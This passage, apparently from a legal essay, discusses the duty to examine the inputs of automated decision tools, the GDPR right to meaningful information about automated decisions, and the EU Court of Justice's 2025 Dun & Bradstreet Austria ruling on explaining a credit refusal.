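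The duty to search thus begins with the list of inputs. This test is broader than functional dependence, because a listed input might have no effect, but narrower than proxy use, because a tool can discriminate through inputs that measure something other than a protected trait. The 2009 kidney equation clearly falls under the duty, as does its replacement, which drops race but keeps age and sex. The rule does not ban such inputs, but it leaves the provider to work out what they do. The difference between a correction and a prediction could matter there.

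The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about how much this right covers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the regulation gives no right to an explanation of a particular decision, and Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that the right to meaningful information about the logic amounts to such a right.

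The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, because a layperson could not understand it. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh the competing interests.

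"Actually applied" again seems to refer to the function the company ran, not to the relation between the data and the target. But the court went further than the US credit rules by requiring an explanation of how the data mattered, which could include a feature's role as a suppressor. A customer who learned only that a company had used her age might assume that it considered people her age unreliable, when the model was using age to correct another figure.

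The court also suggested that telling the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be sufficient. This is the intervention on the input, and it again fails when two grounds are each sufficient. If late payments and a short employment history were each enough for a refusal, the customer would learn that changing either one alone would have made no difference, but not why the company refused her.
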